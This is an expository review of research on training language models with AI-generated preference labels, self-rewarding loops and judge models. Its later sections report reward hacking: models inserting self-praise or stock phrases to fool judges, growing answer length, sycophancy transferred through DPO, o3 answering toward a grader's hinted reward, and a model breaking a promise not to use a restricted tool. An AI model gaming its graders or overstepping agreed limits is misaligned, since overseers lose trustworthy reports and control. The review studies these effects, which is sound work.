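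Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, came close to repeating Google's experiment with newer models. They used the same summary data and Anthropic's dialogue data, with GPT-4o as the judge and DPO as the training method. The policy was a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not people, compared the results with the baseline, and preferred the trained policy this often:

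| Labels used for training | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Cleaned human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The AI labels performed about as well as the original human labels. With 4,000 test prompts, even the 1.8-point gap in dialogue could be chance. But neither set of labels improved the dialogue policy much, so the similar results there mostly mean that both failed.

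The cleaned labels did better in dialogue, by a margin too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test prompts. To make them, the team trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed every label the model contradicted, without anyone rechecking the pairs. This reversed 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. The human labels evidently contained useful information that the first policy had not learned because of random errors, which a reward model could average out.

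The same method works less well on an AI judge's labels. Xu and colleagues repeatedly trained reward models on labels from GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, and kept the pairs that looked reliable. Without human corrections, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 75.7% on dialogue over five rounds, and from 74.7% to 75.2% on summaries. When humans corrected a small share of the pairs, it reached 87.7% on dialogue and 83.7% on summaries. Systematic errors would be expected to produce this pattern, since a reward model that learns them is unlikely to flag them. The test favours human judgement, because it used cleaned human labels as the right answers. Xu and colleagues also didn't tune GPT-4o's prompts, whereas Google had tuned its prompts for each task.

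The training algorithm can also affect whether machine or human labels produce the better policy. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), the machine labels came from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Human evaluators compared policies trained on these labels with policies trained on 50,000 original human labels from Anthropic's dialogue data. They preferred the probe-label policies when training used IPO, a relative of DPO, but preferred the human-label policies when it used DPO, which is more sensitive to wrong labels. The evaluation was small, and its results may not apply to labels from a prompted judge.

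No one seems to have published a repeat of the full experiment with current models, human raters and matched sets of human and AI labels. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues still rely on the Google paper for the claim that AI labels can match human ones. Some recent work does test AI-based rewards with human raters. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), human raters preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of comparisons and the untrained one in 8.7%, with ties in the rest. Four model judges also favoured the trained policy, in 57% to 62% of comparisons. But the experiment didn't include a policy trained on human labels, so it can't show which labels are better.

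The larger gap in Google's test is that it did not cover longer tasks. The summaries were about 160 characters long, and a rater could check one against the post in a minute. A developer can learn little from the result about labels for an agent's work on a large program, where neither a person nor an AI judge can tell how good the work is just by reading it.

### Medicine, law and employment

Lee and colleagues warned against relying on AI labels in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and employment, because the AI labeller's biases could pass to the model being trained and grow in the process. They wanted human experts, trained to follow strict labelling policies, to remain the standard in those fields.

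A test with much newer AI judges supports the warning for medicine. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had 149 physicians compare answers to questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and the three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs. They generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but often ranked the other systems differently.

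The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the AI judges' rankings of the systems matched the physicians' rankings. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over five criteria, it was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. Combining the judges didn't help, as tau was then −0.07. The judges' ratings also differed more between systems than the physicians' ratings did.

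Some of the mismatch is unimportant. There are only four systems to rank, so one swapped pair changes tau by a third, and the physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally for accuracy. GPT-5.5's result is more serious, because it rated its own answers highly while the physicians ranked them last on all five criteria. Two physicians judging the same pair agreed about 75% of the time, much like the crowdworkers who compared Reddit summaries.

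## Ranking answers or copying a stronger model: the Stanford and Toyota test

A developer who can use a strong model to compare answers can also use it to write answers for a smaller model to copy. In 2023, several makers of open chat models used both methods, fine-tuning a small model on answers from one OpenAI model and then training it further on preference labels from a stronger OpenAI model.

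A popular source of labels was UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 64,000 prompts. According to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 answered each prompt, and GPT-4 scored every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reports that a reward model trained only on this dataset predicted human choices in four other datasets better than earlier open reward models did, by more than 6 percent on average.

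The best-known model trained this way was Hugging Face's Zephyr. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. They then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback. For each prompt, the preferred answer was the one GPT-4 scored highest, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the other three.

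Training took a few hours. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, Zephyr got 7.34. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained on many human labels, got 6.86. Zephyr needed no new human annotation, although OpenAI had used human feedback to train both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Tunstall and colleagues concluded that preference learning was critical to the result.

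### The same prompts with different teachers

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested another explanation, that the preference labels helped mainly because they came from a better model. These small models were first trained on answers from GPT-3.5, and then on preference labels from GPT-4. If so, training them on GPT-4's answers from the start should work just as well.

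The team, from Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute, took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The prompts came with answers from GPT-3.5, and the team had GPT-4 and Claude answer them too. It then trained base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families. Some simply copied one teacher's answers to all the prompts. Others went through a two-step recipe:

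1. The base model learned to reproduce the teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts.
2. The model then learned from AI feedback on the other 90%. It answered these prompts itself, and the training program paired each of its answers with the teacher's. A judge, either GPT-4 or Claude, picked the better answer in each pair, and DPO trained the model on these labels.

The first step used only 10% of the prompts because more examples had barely improved Llama 7B. Pairs normally consist of two answers from the model being trained, but the team included the teacher's answer because this gave better results and they wanted to test AI feedback at its best.

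The test was AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. An evaluator compared each model's answers with an older OpenAI model's and reported how often each model won. The team used the same model as judge and evaluator, with the same prompt wording. This should have favoured the two-step recipe, which trains a model to satisfy the preferences that the test measures.

### Copying GPT-4 did as well as learning from its labels

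With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, the judge's labels could raise the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over copying alone, which matches the pattern in Zephyr. But for every base model, models that copied GPT-4's answers did at least as well as the two-step models. The same was true when Claude replaced GPT-4. When GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, its labels gave little or no improvement over copying alone.

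The earlier recipes therefore mixed the benefit of comparing answers with the benefit of using a stronger model as the judge. Training on GPT-4's labels seemed to help a lot because the model had first learned to copy examples from GPT-3.5, a weaker model.

Llama 7B was an exception, improving only modestly with GPT-4 as the judge. It won 45.0% of comparisons after the two-step recipe, while Mistral 7B won 71.1%. To find out whether Llama's answers had made poor training pairs, the team swapped the two models' preference data. Llama then won 47.6% and Mistral 68.5%. With standard errors of about 1.7 points, both changes could be due to chance. Most of the 26-point gap evidently came from the base models, not the training pairs.

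The comparison between copying and labels has some weaknesses. The team tried several learning rates for copying but only one for DPO, which may have lowered the two-step recipe's scores. With 805 instructions, gaps of less than about five points could be due to chance. No people rated the answers, and an evaluator model may favour text that resembles its own, which would help the models that copied it. Repeating the experiment with Claude has the same problem, because Claude both wrote the copied answers and evaluated the results.

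Even a tie would favour copying, because it is simpler and can be cheaper. A judge has to read the prompt and both answers before choosing, and Sharma and colleagues point out that this can cost more than generating a new answer.

The Stanford and Toyota researchers also warn against applying the result to human feedback. People may lack the time or knowledge to write the detailed answers that raters prefer, so training on human preference labels can improve on training on human-written examples. A stronger judge also isn't always necessary, since Google got gains from a judge no larger than the model being trained.

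### Why labels can't supply a missing answer

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the advantage of copying using an artificial problem with 100 possible actions, each with a known reward. A teacher usually picks actions near the 80th percentile, and a student picks actions near the 40th. One version of the student learned from 500,000 of the teacher's actions, and another from 500,000 pairs of the student's own actions, labelled by their true reward.

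The version that copied the teacher earned more on average, though its choices varied more. Correct labels improved the other version, but it remained far below the teacher because the pairs contained hardly any of the best actions.

The formula for the best policy explains the difficulty. It multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(reward / β). Suppose an excellent answer scores one point more than an ordinary one, and β is 0.1. Training can multiply the odds of the excellent answer by exp(10), or about 22,000. The trained policy then writes that answer 96% of the time if the starting model writes it once in 1,000 attempts, but only 2% of the time if the starting model writes it once in a million.

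Even that 2% is optimistic, because a dataset of 41,000 pairs, about the number in the Stanford and Toyota experiment, would almost certainly contain no example of such a rare answer. The reward model would have to extrapolate to score it. A lower β would make the answer more common, but it would also make any bad answer that the reward model scores too highly more common.

The real experiment gave the labels a better chance of helping than the artificial one did, because every pair included an answer from the teacher. But when the teacher was GPT-3.5, GPT-4 could only choose between GPT-3.5's answer and the student's, so its labels couldn't show what GPT-4 would have written itself.

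### Learning from two weak answers

A year later, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that comparing two answers can teach a model something that neither answer demonstrates. In their simplest experiment, they counted bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 per answer, which fell to 4.4 after fine-tuning on answers with three headings. When they instead used DPO to make the model prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, the average rose to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference gave an average of 1.1, and using pairs in which both answers had three headings gave 6.1, close to the original 5.9.

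The model had learned the direction of the difference, and nothing in the pairs limited it to three. The same process can work on a useful quality such as correctness.

Suppose a small model answers 70% of arithmetic questions correctly, a still smaller one 50%, and the student 80%. Training the student to copy the better small model would pull its accuracy down towards 70%. Suppose the student instead learns from pairs of answers, one from each small model, with the better model's answer always labelled as preferred, without checking it. In 35% of pairs only the preferred answer is right (0.7 × 0.5), and in 15% only the rejected one is (0.3 × 0.5). So when exactly one answer is right, it is the preferred one 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a score advantage of 0.85 for right answers. With β at 1, the best policy multiplies the student's odds of being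 right by exp(0.85), or 2.33. The odds rise from 4:1 to 9.3:1, which takes accuracy from 80% to 90%.

This calculation assumes that the student learns to favour right answers in general, and that the two small models don't differ in other ways that matter.

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers had collected answers from much larger models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used answers from two small models instead, and they always marked the larger model's answer as preferred, without a judge. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks.

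| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Tülu 3 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o's top choice | Lower-scoring answers | – | 63.0 |

The best pair matched the original data. However, Qwen 2.5 3B was about as good as the student overall and twice as good on one mathematics test, so some of the student's improvement in mathematics could have come just from moving towards the preferred answers. The pair in the first row of Qwen models is better evidence for the hypothesis. Qwen 2.5 1.5B solved 66.2% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the student solved 76.0% before training and 79.8% afterwards.

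Relabeling the best dataset with GPT-4o did not improve results. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, and the model trained on its labels averaged 62.9.

The team also removed from UltraFeedback every answer from a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. Training Llama 3.1 8B to copy the remaining preferred answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same pairs, which also uses the rejected answers, raised the score slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5. Compared with copying alone, using the rejected answers made a difference of more than eight points.

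Geng and colleagues tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, using GPT-4o to score the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between the paired models' scores grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. The student got worse when it was trained to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a model with 32 or 14 billion parameters. The researchers suspect that DPO trained it away from good behaviour because both answers in these pairs were much better than its own.

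They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method that sorts inputs into two classes. Each model is a direction in space, and the closer it is to the true direction, the more accurate the model. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The difference between the two teachers points partly towards the true direction even if both are poor. The teachers' errors also push the student in wrong directions, but in a space with many dimensions they are usually almost perpendicular to the student's own errors and do little harm if training stops in time. This may hold less well for language models, which learn from much of the same text and can share mistakes.

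### Size-based labels in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI used this method on a large scale for its open Olmo 3 models. To train the reasoning versions, it marked answers from Qwen3 32B as preferred over answers from Qwen3 0.6B on 200,000 prompts. It did this because too few open reasoning models were available to give a judge a varied set of answers.

*Olmo 3* (2025) compares the two ways of using these answers on a development model with 7 billion parameters. The model averaged 70.3 on ten tests before this stage, 64.5 after copying Qwen3 32B's answers, and 72.9 after DPO on the pairs. Copying lowered the average even though Qwen3 32B, unlike the small models in the Tülu experiment, was stronger than the student, averaging 83.2. The developers attribute the drop to the student having already learned from better examples. The benefit of DPO lasted through later reinforcement learning,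 which used mostly tasks with checkable answers. In single runs, the model averaged 74.1 with the DPO stage and 71.9 without it.

For the chat versions, which answer without long reasoning, the team also used a judge. Using better models to write the answers and GPT-4.1 to judge them did not at first improve on an older dataset (55.4 against 55.5). Most of the answers were good, so the two in a pair differed little. The team then included answers from weak models in each set and used the worst answer as the rejected one in the pair, which raised the score to 57.4. Pairs labelled by model size scored 57.6, and combining both kinds of pair scored 60.4.

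The developers conclude that the two sources of labels complement each other. But about two thirds of the gain in the average score, from 57.6 to 60.4, came from one of the nine tests, a set of reasoning problems called BigBenchHard, so the gain is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it appears.

### Other differences between large and small models

A rule that always prefers the larger model's answer also rewards traits typical of large models. For example, they tend to write longer answers, so the Olmo team removed chat pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens.

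Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single feature predicts the labels when the same two models write every pair:

accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × |p − q|

Here p and q are the shares of each model's answers that have the feature. In the arithmetic example, correctness predicts the label 60% of the time. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 20%, bullet points predict the label 80% of the time. The student may then learn more about bullet points than about arithmetic. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because this error is systematic.

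In the Stanford and Toyota test, training a small OLMo 2 model on answers from many models, labeled by a judge, raised its average score by 4.8 points. Training it on datasets from single pairs of models lowered the score by 0.1 points on average. For one pair, a simple classifier could perfectly separate preferred from rejected answers to school mathematics problems using only their formatting. Drawing answers from nine models without a judge worked better than single pairs for three of the four student models tested, but much worse than the judged data.

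Geng and colleagues had found the opposite with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, where a single pair matched the judged data (55.0 against 54.8). The two groups used different students, pairs and tests, and it isn't clear which difference matters. At the least, the size rule is less dependable than the first results suggested.

It can also pass on a fault that is hard to find in the data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate for Olmo 3 7B rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Training only on the size-labelled pairs gave a rate of 35%, and reversing their labels gave 0.6%.

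Qwen3 32B, the source of the preferred answers, gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, but the training data contained no clear examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of the full dataset was conversations with more than one turn, and removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs didn't solve the problem. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone increased the behaviour less than half as much as DPO did, so the rejected answers had made it worse. GPT-judged pairs also increased it less than half as much, probably because their preferred answers came from many models.

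### When comparisons add something to copying

Training a student model to copy a teacher's answers teaches it to imitate everything the teacher does, including what the student already does better. Training on comparisons teaches it the difference between two answers, so it can become better than both. If the student has learned little from strong models and the developer can get a strong model's answers, copying is simpler and may work just as well. Comparisons are more useful when the student has little left to gain from imitation, as with Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, or when there is no better model to imitate.

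One result from Sharma and colleagues doesn't fit this account well. When GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, the models should also have had little left to learn from further copying, yet the labels barely helped. The reason could be the single learning rate used for DPO or the older base models, but the experiment can't distinguish between them.

The size rule needs neither a human labeller nor a judge, but somebody still has to know which model is better. Size is usually a reliable guide within one model family, but often not across families. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, clearly outperforms Qwen1.5 4B, which has twice as many parameters. Curci and colleagues therefore ranked their nine models by benchmark scores, which depend on questions and answers that somebody had to check.

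## Self-rewarding models and errors that build up over rounds

A self-rewarding model scores its own answers and trains on the results, and the updated model then scores the next batch. The method suits developers who have no stronger model to copy or to use as a judge. If training improves the model's judging as well as its answers, each round could start with better labels than the last.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried this at Meta with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They fine-tuned the model on 3,200 answers that people had written for Open Assistant, a public dataset that also contains human rankings of several answers to the same prompt. A fine-tuned model scored the ranked answers and explained its scores, and the team kept 1,630 evaluations that agreed with the human rankings to use as examples of how to judge.

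Each later round had five steps:

1. A model wrote new prompts by imitating existing ones. In the main experiment this was a fixed chat version of Llama 2, though the team found that the model in training could also do it.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored every answer three times, and the program averaged the scores.
4. The best and worst answers became a preference pair, unless their scores were equal.
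5. DPO trained the model on these pairs.

The scoring prompt awards up to five points, one at a time. An answer earns the first for relevance, the second for addressing a substantial part of the question, and the third for answering its basic elements usefully. It earns the fourth for being clear and well organised, and the fifth for being expert, with nothing superfluous. With this prompt, the model's ordering matched people's on 65.1% of pairs before it was trained as a judge, compared with only 26.6% with another five-point prompt that had it choose a quality level instead of adding up points.

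| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training data | Human-derived examples | 3,964 self-labelled pairs | 6,942 self-labelled pairs |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The win rates came from GPT-4's judgments and were not corrected for answer length, which had more than doubled by the third round. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written each answer, and they too favoured the later rounds. But the gains were mostly in areas such as writing and the humanities. Between the first and third rounds, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on school mathematics problems and from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of hard science questions.

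The judge's improvement is the more interesting result, because nobody gave it new examples of judging after the first round. But its agreement rose by only three points, which could be chance with 541 test examples. The examples based on human rankings had raised agreement by more than 13 points. The process also wasn't fully self-contained, since the team used Claude 2's comparisons to decide when to stop training.

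### How a fixed bonus adds up

Yuan and colleagues stopped after three rounds and did not establish whether their model was learning to exploit its own judge. A simple calculation shows how that could happen even if the judge never gets worse.

Suppose a policy's answers average 300 words, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 words. Take again a judge with a half-point bonus for length, here for every extra 100 words, which really make an answer 0.3 points worse. The net gain in score is 0.002 points per word. For a bell curve, the formula for the best policy moves the average by

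variance × score per word / β

With β at 0.2, this is 10,000 × 0.002 / 0.2, or 100 words. In the second round, the answers already average 400 words. But the judge compares them only with each other, so the longer one in each pair gets the same bonus as in the first round.

| | Average length | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 300 words | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 400 words | −0.3 | +0.2 |
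| After round 2 | 500 words | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| After round 3 | 600 words | −0.9 | +0.6 |

The KL penalty does little to stop this if each round uses the previous round's model as its reference. Each round then moves the policy 0.5 nats from its starting point, but after three rounds the policy is 4.5 nats from the original model, nine times as far. If every round used the original model as its reference, the average would stay at 400 words, but any useful improvement would also be limited to what one round can achieve.

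The decline is easy to miss when comparing only neighbouring rounds. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a careful rater would prefer the earlier round's answer to the next round's 57% of the time, but the original model's answer to the third round's 71% of the time. Real judges probably stop rewarding length at some point, so the growth wouldn't continue forever.

### A theory about confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that repeated rounds make the final model much less dependent on a weak initial model. Its theory replaces the scoring prompt with a simpler reward, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer. Each round penalizes the model for moving away from the previous round's model.

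With this reward and β at 1, the best policy squares the probability of each answer and rescales the results to sum to 1. Each round therefore makes the model more certain of the answer it already favoured. If it starts by giving one answer 60% and another 40%, the probability of the first rises to 69%, 84% and then 96% over three rounds.

A weak start in this theory is an unsure one. Fu and colleagues measure it with κ, the average over prompts of

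1 / (probability of the model's most likely answer)

If the model gives the most likely token a 90% chance at each of 50 steps, the answer made of those tokens has a probability of about 0.5%. κ is then about 194, and the model would write this answer about once in 194 attempts, so it may hardly appear in a single round of training.

Here, a round fails if the model ends it with a probability of 50% or less on its own top answer. In the hardest cases, the failure rate after one round is at least on the order of √(κ/n), where n is the number of training examples. If κ is about as large as n, no algorithm can make one round reliable.

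For T rounds with fresh samples, the failure rate is at most on the order of

(1/√n) × (1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2))

leaving out logarithms and some constants. Here κ describes the starting model, and c is the lowest probability that the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round. With n at 10,000 and c at 0.01, each extra round divides the second term by about 3.3. The proof assumes that c stays above zero, that the top answer keeps a clear lead over the runner-up, and that the model is flexible enough to represent the ideal policy.

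Repetition improves this bound less than the exponential decay suggests. Because c covers the starting model too, κ can't be larger than 1/c, and the second term can't be larger than the first. Removing the second term therefore halves the bound at most. The real failure rate might fall faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

A more serious limitation is that the model can become more confident without becoming more accurate. If the 60% answer in the example is wrong, three rounds leave the model 96% confident in it. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds don't aim to fit any outside preference. Their theory explains how an uncertain model can settle on an answer, which helps when the answers it already rates as most likely are mostly right, but it doesn't show that errors shrink.

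### Higher scores for the same work

Results from smaller models suggest errors can grow quickly. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) ran two self-rewarding rounds on Llama models with about 7 billion parameters and tested them on questions with known answers. Llama 2's average accuracy fell from 49.4% to 48.0% and then 40.1%, while the stronger Llama 3's went from 80.2% to 81.0% and then 80.7%. Because models this small judge poorly with a scoring prompt, the team ranked answers by how much training had raised their probability, which is the reward implicit in DPO.

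Wang and colleagues attribute the build-up of errors to forced choices between answers of similar quality. A model may pick one almost at random, but training treats that pick as a certain label, so a random error can become a systematic preference that the next round's judge inherits. Even with Llama 3, judges from successive rounds ordered only 39% to 46% of pairs the same way, below the 50% expected by chance. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) compared two ways of judging with the same model, a scoring prompt and DPO's implicit reward, and found that they gave inconsistent preferences on about half of the samples.

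Scores can also inflate without any training. In *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), models translated sentences, then listed the errors in their own translations and rewrote the translations over ten rounds. A model kept a rewrite only if it scored the new version higher. Scores ran from −25 to 0, with 0 for a perfect translation. To measure the inflation, a graduate student rated 50 translations from Yoruba by each of three models before the rewriting and 50 after it.

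GPT-4 overrated its translations by 8.1 points at the start and 14.6 at the end. For Gemini the figure rose from 9.6 to 17.6, and for GPT-3.5 from 19.6 to 21.9. The student found no measurable improvement in the translations. GPT-4 translated a sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic as one about four rats that had developed diabetes. After two rewrites, it gave its version a perfect score, while the student gave it −11.

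Some of this growth would occur with any noisy judge, because the answer with the highest score is often one the judge overrated by chance. If translations are equally good and their scores have random errors, the top-scoring one is overrated on average by about one standard deviation when there are four and about two when there are 32. Xu and colleagues also found that overrating grew when models chose the best of several translations, as self-rewarding models do. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 overrated a single translation by 8.8 points and its favourite out of 32 by 20.9. These figures combine chance errors with a real preference for the model's own style, and only the preference is sure to favour the same kind of answer in the next round.

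*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used far more human ratings. GPT-3.5 edited 23 college application essays five times, taking turns as author and judge. Three people then rated each version against the same criteria, without seeing the others. The judge's ratings went up, but the human ratings levelled off and fell after the last edit. Human ratings for grammar and punctuation also kept rising, but those for depth, detail and style stalled after one edit or later declined.

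Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay alone, gave ratings close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from the editing conversation, not from a general inability to rate essays. When the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts, the gap between the judge's ratings and the human ones was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 showed less inflation. In the translation study, the largest Llama 2 model's self-bias levelled off after about five rewrites, while the smaller models' self-bias kept growing. Stronger models may be less prone to the problem, but none of these experiments used recent models.

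### Remedies that held and remedies that failed

Wang and colleagues address this by trusting labels less when successive judges disagree. If the judges order 73% of pairs the same way, training treats each label as a soft label of 0.73. With this change, the decline stopped. After two rounds, Llama 3 reached 83.4% and Llama 2 reached 50.5%, only about a point above where Llama 2 began. The method can't catch an error that both judges share.

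Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems, using the same model as the judge. The judge was asked whether each answer was correct, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching the result of training with the true answers.

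With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had started repeating its result and adding phrases like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", much as Anthropic's over-trained models had picked up stock phrases in 2022. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the model being trained learned wording that most of the four accepted.

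Giving the judge correct answers worked much better. When Rentschler and Roberts did this for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it fell only slightly. One possible reason is that the reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability of saying "Yes". A stock phrase that raises this probability from 90% to 99% adds about 0.1 to the reward, but a wrong answer scores −6.9 if the informed judge gives "Yes" a 0.1% chance. A few problems with known answers could therefore outweigh many small gains from stock phrases. With a reward that penalizes wrong answers less heavily, more of these problems might be needed.

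A policy can learn to exploit a fixed outside judge's mistakes, even though the judge can't inherit the policy's. In the same study, accuracy peaked and then declined with two frozen outside judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this on harder mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash with the weaker Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The policy soon became better at mathematics than the judge. After that, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

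The DeepMind team then added an opponent that argued against each solution before the judge decided. The opponent was the same model as the policy, and it received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Judging stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak instead of declining. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the opponent, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when an answer checker replaced the judge. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

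Without a word limit, the opponent exploited the judge's preference for length, making its arguments longer until it won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped the opponent from fully explaining complicated errors.

At least one frozen judge remained reliable without an opponent. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) adjusted a judge's probabilities to match how often answers by four other models were correct, then froze the judge. Over the 25,600 answers in each training run, the judge's average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy, and longer answers earned no extra reward. This result may depend on how well the original adjustment covers the policy's later answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge tuned on 15 software projects matched human labels 80% of the time on those projects but 51.9% on the full set of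 54. A program that rewrote prompts to raise this system's scores began every explanation with boilerplate full of keywords that the judge scored highly.

Collecting new human labels on the current policy's outputs in every round should also help. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds, using a large reward model in place of human labellers. The best method trained each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from the original fine-tuned model each time. The learned reward moved closer to the simulated human preferences, but a small gap remained after four rounds. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier damage. In the length example, restarting would discard the extra words that earlier rounds had added.

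When part of a task has a checkable result, a rule can score that part and a judge can score the rest. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict what a computer environment would return after an action. The model could raise the judge's score by inserting praise for itself into the prediction. The developers based a fraction of the reward on exact checks, so praise earned nothing where only one output was correct. Such checks are hardest to write for open-ended answers, which are the reason developers wanted a judge.

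### Models that learn what the grader wants

Even when grading is accurate during training, a model may learn to pursue the score itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader can be a judge, an answer checker or a monitor. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt suggested that a grader would reward even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3 reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

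Ordinary tests can't separate a reward-seeking model from one that follows its developer's wishes, as long as the grader and the developer want the same thing. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

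grader gap = rate of style A when the grader rewards A − rate of style A when the grader rewards B

The other party always prefers the opposite style to the grader, so a positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. Putting the belief into training documents also makes the model less likely to recognise a planted instruction as a test.

The team applied this to versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run. Later versions sided with the grader more strongly, on average, across 14 coding tests. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so training had not simply made the model more responsive to anyone's wishes.

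*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) includes a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without it. An early version of the model broke its promise in 40% of cases when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and in 24% when they described one that rewarded honesty. A late version broke it in 87% and 9% of cases, respectively.

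Better graders might not remove this tendency. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what an accurate grader will reward gets the same reward as a model with the intended aims, so training doesn't favour either. The two models would behave differently where the grader is wrong or missing. Training against a particular bad behaviour might also teach the reward-seeking model only that graders now penalise that behaviour.

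The researchers checked their measure on models with known habits. Redwood Research had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward. On one coding style, this version had a grader gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned the habit less strongly. The o3 results come from a single training run, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. The o3 versions tested also had no safety training, so the results are weak evidence about how the released o3 behaves.

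## Hidden traits that pass from judge to student

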